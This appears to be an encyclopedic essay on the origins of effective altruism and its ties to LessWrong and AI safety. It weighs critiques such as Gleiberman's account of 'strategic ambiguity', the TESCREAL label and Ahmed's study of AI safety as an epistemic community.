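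Carey was happy to call Ord and MacAskill the founders, although he guessed that they had done only about 20% of the work. Anthis guessed that their share of the hours was much lower. Neither had records to count, and the answer depends on which work counts as founding. The Oxford group chose the name, so it did most of the work if only work for organisations that called themselves effective altruist counts. Its share is much smaller if the total also includes the work of GiveWell's analysts and everyone who argued about charity on a forum after 2006.

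The two men agreed that something like effective altruism would probably have arisen without Ord and MacAskill. Utilitarians were already finding one another through GiveWell, academic research, Felicifia and Facebook. Carey added that the movement might have had a different character. A movement that grew up around GiveWell alone might have taken much longer to accept AI risk as a cause. Ord worked at an institute that studied extinction, whereas GiveWell's co-founder told donors in 2012 not to support the Singularity Institute.

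Luke Muehlhauser objected to a different claim, the Centre for Effective Altruism's statement that the movement had grown mainly out of Giving What We Can. He pointed out that LessWrong and GiveWell were already growing before Giving What We Can existed, with largely the same ideas and people. Both did predate the pledge's formal launch, and LessWrong was the most common route into effective altruism in the 2014 survey, though that survey is limited evidence. Muehlhauser was therefore right that the Centre's history left out a large part of the membership. Carey could still reply that LessWrong's readers mostly joined organisations that people in Oxford had set up.

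### Did LessWrong take over a poverty movement?

The most forceful recent version of the takeover story is *The sad decline of effective altruism* (2026), by an early member of Giving What We Can who helped run a university group in the mid-2010s. That group took its moral ideas from philosophers such as Singer and its practical ones from GiveWell. Its main concern was poverty, and many members were also trying to eat less meat. The essay blames LessWrong above all for turning the effective altruism movement towards AI, and accuses Leverage Research of taking control of the Centre for Effective Altruism in the late 2010s.

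The essay is good evidence of what many members believed they had joined. But an accusation about 2018 cannot explain a change that had happened by 2016, when AI became a priority for Open Philanthropy. Leverage's earlier role fits the idea of a takeover better, because it ran the first Summit in 2013, where donors to poverty charities spent a week with rationalists. However, the record shows that the people in charge in Oxford were already interested in extinction before then, so this was not a takeover.

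### Poverty in public, extinction in private

That record is the basis of the most thorough outside criticism. Gleiberman (2023) argues in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* that the movement had cared about AI and extinction from the start, and that this was "hidden in plain sight". She was a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp who spent four years reading effective altruists' forums, blogs, deleted web pages and accounts. She did not interview members, because she expected them to be more candid with one another than with her. Her paper draws on 4,836 documents, including 849 from the EA Forum, 242 from LessWrong and 106 from Felicifia.

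She found early signs of interest in existential risk among many of the people who built the movement:

| Person | Part in the movement | Early sign of interest in existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord | Co-founded Giving What We Can | 2003, when he met Bostrom |
| Jason Matheny | Introduced Ord to health measures for comparing charities | 2006, when he called reducing the risk the cheapest way to save lives |
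| Carl Shulman | Directed careers research at 80,000 Hours | 2007, in a post on Felicifia |
| Robert Wiblin | Ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, 2013–15 | 2009, on his blog |
| Nick Beckstead | Started the first American chapter of Giving What We Can | 2010 |
| William MacAskill | Co-founded Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours | 2010, when he included it among causes in a forum post |

She cites Ord's collaboration with Bostrom in 2004, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the paper they published in 2006 was about people's resistance to human enhancement, not extinction. Ord's recollection is much better evidence. He wrote in *The Precipice* (2020) that he thought Bostrom had introduced him to existential risk on the day they met, and that they had been talking about it ever since. He therefore knew the argument about six years before he launched a pledge to fight poverty.

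Gleiberman also explains how the same words could apply to both concerns. In the movement's public material, impartiality means that a child in Malawi matters as much as a child next door. Among committed members, it also means that people born a million years from now matter as much as people alive today. Cause neutrality is first a reason for a donor to prefer malaria nets to the local animal shelter, and later a reason to prefer AI safety to malaria nets. At each step, the newcomer applies a principle they have already accepted. Gleiberman calls this a "credibility bridge" and thinks it leads people to beliefs they would have rejected at the start.

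In 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism similarly described recruitment as a funnel, with a large audience at the top and a few people in full-time careers at the bottom. The 2017 survey had noted that newcomers usually cared most about poverty and that AI appealed to them more over time.

### How deliberate was it?

Two people can both sincerely want to "do the most good" and still give to different charities. Thephrase implies funding malaria nets if nobody can influence the distant future, and preventing extinction if somebody can. Its breadth therefore does not prove that anybody was hiding anything. To show that the ambiguity was a strategy, Gleiberman needs statements from people who said it was, and she found several.

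The clearest example is utilitymonster, the Felicifia member who had advised students on careers. In 2011 a student noticed that High Impact Careers, the future 80,000 Hours, always talked about saving lives and never mentioned other things to donate to. Utilitymonster, a leader of Giving What We Can, replied that the organisation was right to talk publicly about saving lives and should "let hardcore members hear about x-risk", so that it could direct resources there if a good opportunity came up.

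Yudkowsky was just as frank in 2013, when he wrote that the parts of effective altruism unconnected with existential risk mattered to him only because they might eventually bring more people into "the actual plot". In 2015 he argued that existential risk could not be the movement's public face, because only sending money to Africa was "immediately comprehensible as Good". In 2018 Jonas Vollmer, who had helped to lead the Swiss organisations behind the poker players' charity, Raising for Effective Giving, said that the charity prioritised the long-term future but that it was "much easier to fundraise for poverty charities".

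These statements are hard to explain away, but they don't show that poverty was only a recruiting tool. Utilitymonster also estimated that only 10–15% of Giving What We Can's ordinary members were heavily interested in existential risk. Yudkowsky ran none of the organisations that recruited people by talking about poverty. Vollmer's charity has raised more for global poverty than for reducing risks from new technologies, and its donors' money largely went where they intended.

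Gleiberman does not doubt that effective altruists sincerely believe they are doing good. Her complaint, which is fair for some of the leaders, is that the public could not see what they thought was best. Beckstead spoke to the press in 2010 and 2011 about ending poverty while he was writing academic work on extinction. MacAskill wrote in 2022 that the idea of helping unknown future people had "initially left me cold", and described coming to believe in it slowly. But in 2012 he had already written approvingly that newcomers to effective altruism were often convinced by the case for preventing extinction. He may not have been convinced himself by then, since people can list a cause without preferring it. Journalists who described the movement's interest in the long-term future as new in 2022 were still wrong.

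Her account fits GiveWell badly. She names it as one of the movement's two original organisations, but Karnofsky criticised the Singularity Institute under his own name on LessWrong and did not make AI a priority until four years later. Her account does not quite fit Singer either. She writes that he apparently regarded extinction as a thought experiment rather than a cause his younger colleagues really supported. His 2015 book did tell readers who disliked such discussions to "never mind", but that same year he co-wrote the handbook's chapter on preventing extinction.

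Other members thought the approach was wrong. The blogger Ozy Brennan complained in 2017 that people who donated only to MIRI were writing introductions that used poverty as the example, and urged everyone to name the cause they really thought best. Jan Kulveit, who ran summer programmes on rationality, recalled finding at a 2016 conference in Oxford that most core members prioritised the far future. He agreed with them but described the movement's communication as "somewhat resembling a conspiracy or a church". By 2019 a guide for local groups advised mentioning AI early so that nobody would feel tricked.

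The philosopher Jeff Sebo, who spoke about animals at EA Global in 2015, suggests that effective altruism is partly "esoteric", meaning that it works better if people do not all aim directly at its real goal (Sebo 2024). His reason is that doing the most good often requires people to choose nearer aims. A doctor who thinks only about her patients may do more good than one who calculates the welfare of the whole world. But if a recruiter chooses the nearer aim for someone else without telling them, the recruit loses the chance to disagree.

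### Where the money went

In the mid-2010s GiveWell's recommended charities received far more money than AI safety did, and even in 2022 only about a third of the movement's funding went to the long-term future and existential risk. If the founders had taken up global poverty only to draw people in, money should have moved to AI once the movement had enough donors. A reader of *The sad decline of effective altruism* made the same point in 2026, citing a database of grants in which most of the money still appeared to go to global health and animal welfare.

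Gleiberman looks instead at the money the movement spent on itself. For example, Open Philanthropy offered university lecturers about $30,000 to $50,000 to create and teach courses on effective altruism or the long-term future. The Centre for Effective Altruism bought Wytham Abbey, a country house near Oxford, for about £15 million, a price she checked by buying copies of the deeds from the land registry. Such spending supports her view that by the early 2020s committed members saw people like themselves as a good use of charitable money. It is weak evidence of attitudes in 2011, when the organisations in Oxford were only just planning to hire paid staff.

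### Transhumanism and the "TESCREAL bundle"

The philosopher Émile Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, trace the connection further back. In 2024 they published a paper about a group of ideologies they call TESCREAL, short for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to improve human bodies and minds, and the extropians were an early branch of that movement. Singularitarians expect machines to overtake human intelligence, and cosmists hope intelligent life will spread through the universe. Torres and Gebru wrote the paper to explain how artificial general intelligence became a leading goal of AI research, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR.

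Torres spent ten years in these communities and worked on AI safety. Interviewed by Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Torres argued that the profit motive is at most half the explanation for AI companies. Two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, had been involved in the same communities and started the company because they already believed superintelligence would be a turning point in history. On this view, the people who warn about AI and the people who build it share a common origin.

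The evidence for transhumanist origins is strong for the Singularity Institute and Bostrom's circle. Yudkowsky set out to hasten the singularity before he worried about it. Pablo Stafforini, who was active on Felicifia and later worked as MacAskill's research assistant, founded the Argentine branch of Bostrom's World Transhumanist Association in 2003. But the two hedge fund analysts who founded GiveWell did not need transhumanism to ask which charities worked, and Singer did not need it in 1972 to argue for giving to famine relief. The acronym TESCREAL includes effective altruism as a whole, although a large part of the movement did not come from transhumanism.

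Gebru and Torres also connect these ideas to eugenics, the effort to improve humanity by controlling who has children. An idea's disreputable origin does not show what its present supporters believe, or whether a particular argument about AI is sound. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative about the people it covers. Some scholars have nevertheless adopted the label. *Whose Safety?* (2026) relies on it to argue that AI safety neglects harms to Black people.

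The science writer Adam Becker covers many of the same people in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*, and argues that many of their hopes and fears have little basis in science. Recent progress in AI has weakened his argument about machine intelligence, but doesn't affect the question of who influenced whom.

### A merger that produced a third community

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues argue that overlapping communities interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk merged into an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They looked at four things that hold it together: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and competitions with cash prizes. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a campus group, choose a job at an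 AI company on the advice of its members, and then read safety research on the same forums.

Ahmed began the project in 2022, when Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to such work. She told Hendrix that some computer scientists had taken his grants without asking about the ideas behind them. She had also met people wearing effective altruist merchandise who said they did not agree with all the ideas but liked the community. In Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, she added that much of the research appeared on forums without peer review and that people built on one another's work very quickly.

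The same habits can look like strengths, because researchers outside universities could work on AI risk before any department would have hired them to do it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* credits them with escaping the baggage of academia but suggests that they may also have lost some of its strengths. Another critique, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), proposes to address the risk of groupthink by requiring researchers to publish their evidence in a form that outsiders can check.

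The word "merged" fits the people Ahmed studied better than it fits the two older communities. Someone could help GiveWell choose malaria charities, or read LessWrong for its essays on probability, without joining the AI safety community. The study also describes that community as it was in the 2020s, so it cannot show whether members had started out in separate groups or had shared both interests from the beginning, as Ord had.

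### Closer or further apart since 2015?

After 2015, the two communities became harder to tell apart on AI but less willing to take responsibility for each other. By June 2024, Good Ventures had stopped funding projects connected with the rationalist community, and some effective altruists were calling for more distance from it. Kulveit objected in a post called *Distancing EA from rationality is foolish*. He distinguished Rationality with a capital R, the community centred on Berkeley with its jargon and social customs, from ordinary rationality, the effort to reason well from evidence. He could understand why people might want to leave the community, but feared that they would also neglect the effort to reason well. He thought that if effective altruists were going to talk less to rationalists, they should put more work into reasoning themselves.

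One reader replied that Kulveit had conflated separate opinions, because a person can dislike the rationalist community, and doubt that improving the world's reasoning is a top cause, without caring any less about thinking clearly. The reader also thought that rationalists were often not very rational in practice and were too open to racism and sexism. Kulveit answered that hardly anyone would admit to opposing reason, so what people said about it was poor evidence of how much they valued it.

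Others still wanted the two communities to stay close. One reader, responding to the May 2025 essay *EA cares too little for accuracy or what's really important*, called them "natural symbiotes". The reader thought that effective altruists want first to do good and value truth because it helps, while rationalists put truth first. On this view, effective altruists may stick with a project that looks good but does harm, and rationalists are more likely to point out the harm.

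The EA Forum still runs on LessWrong's software, and writers can easily post the same essay on both sites. According to *The sad decline of effective altruism*, MacAskill complained in 2025 that the exciting discussions about AI were now happening on LessWrong. Karnofsky, who once criticized the Singularity Institute, now works on AI safety at Anthropic.

*The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. They are grateful to effective altruism for pointing them to the problem, but they want to build organisations and political alliances far larger than a movement with an unusual philosophy could attract.
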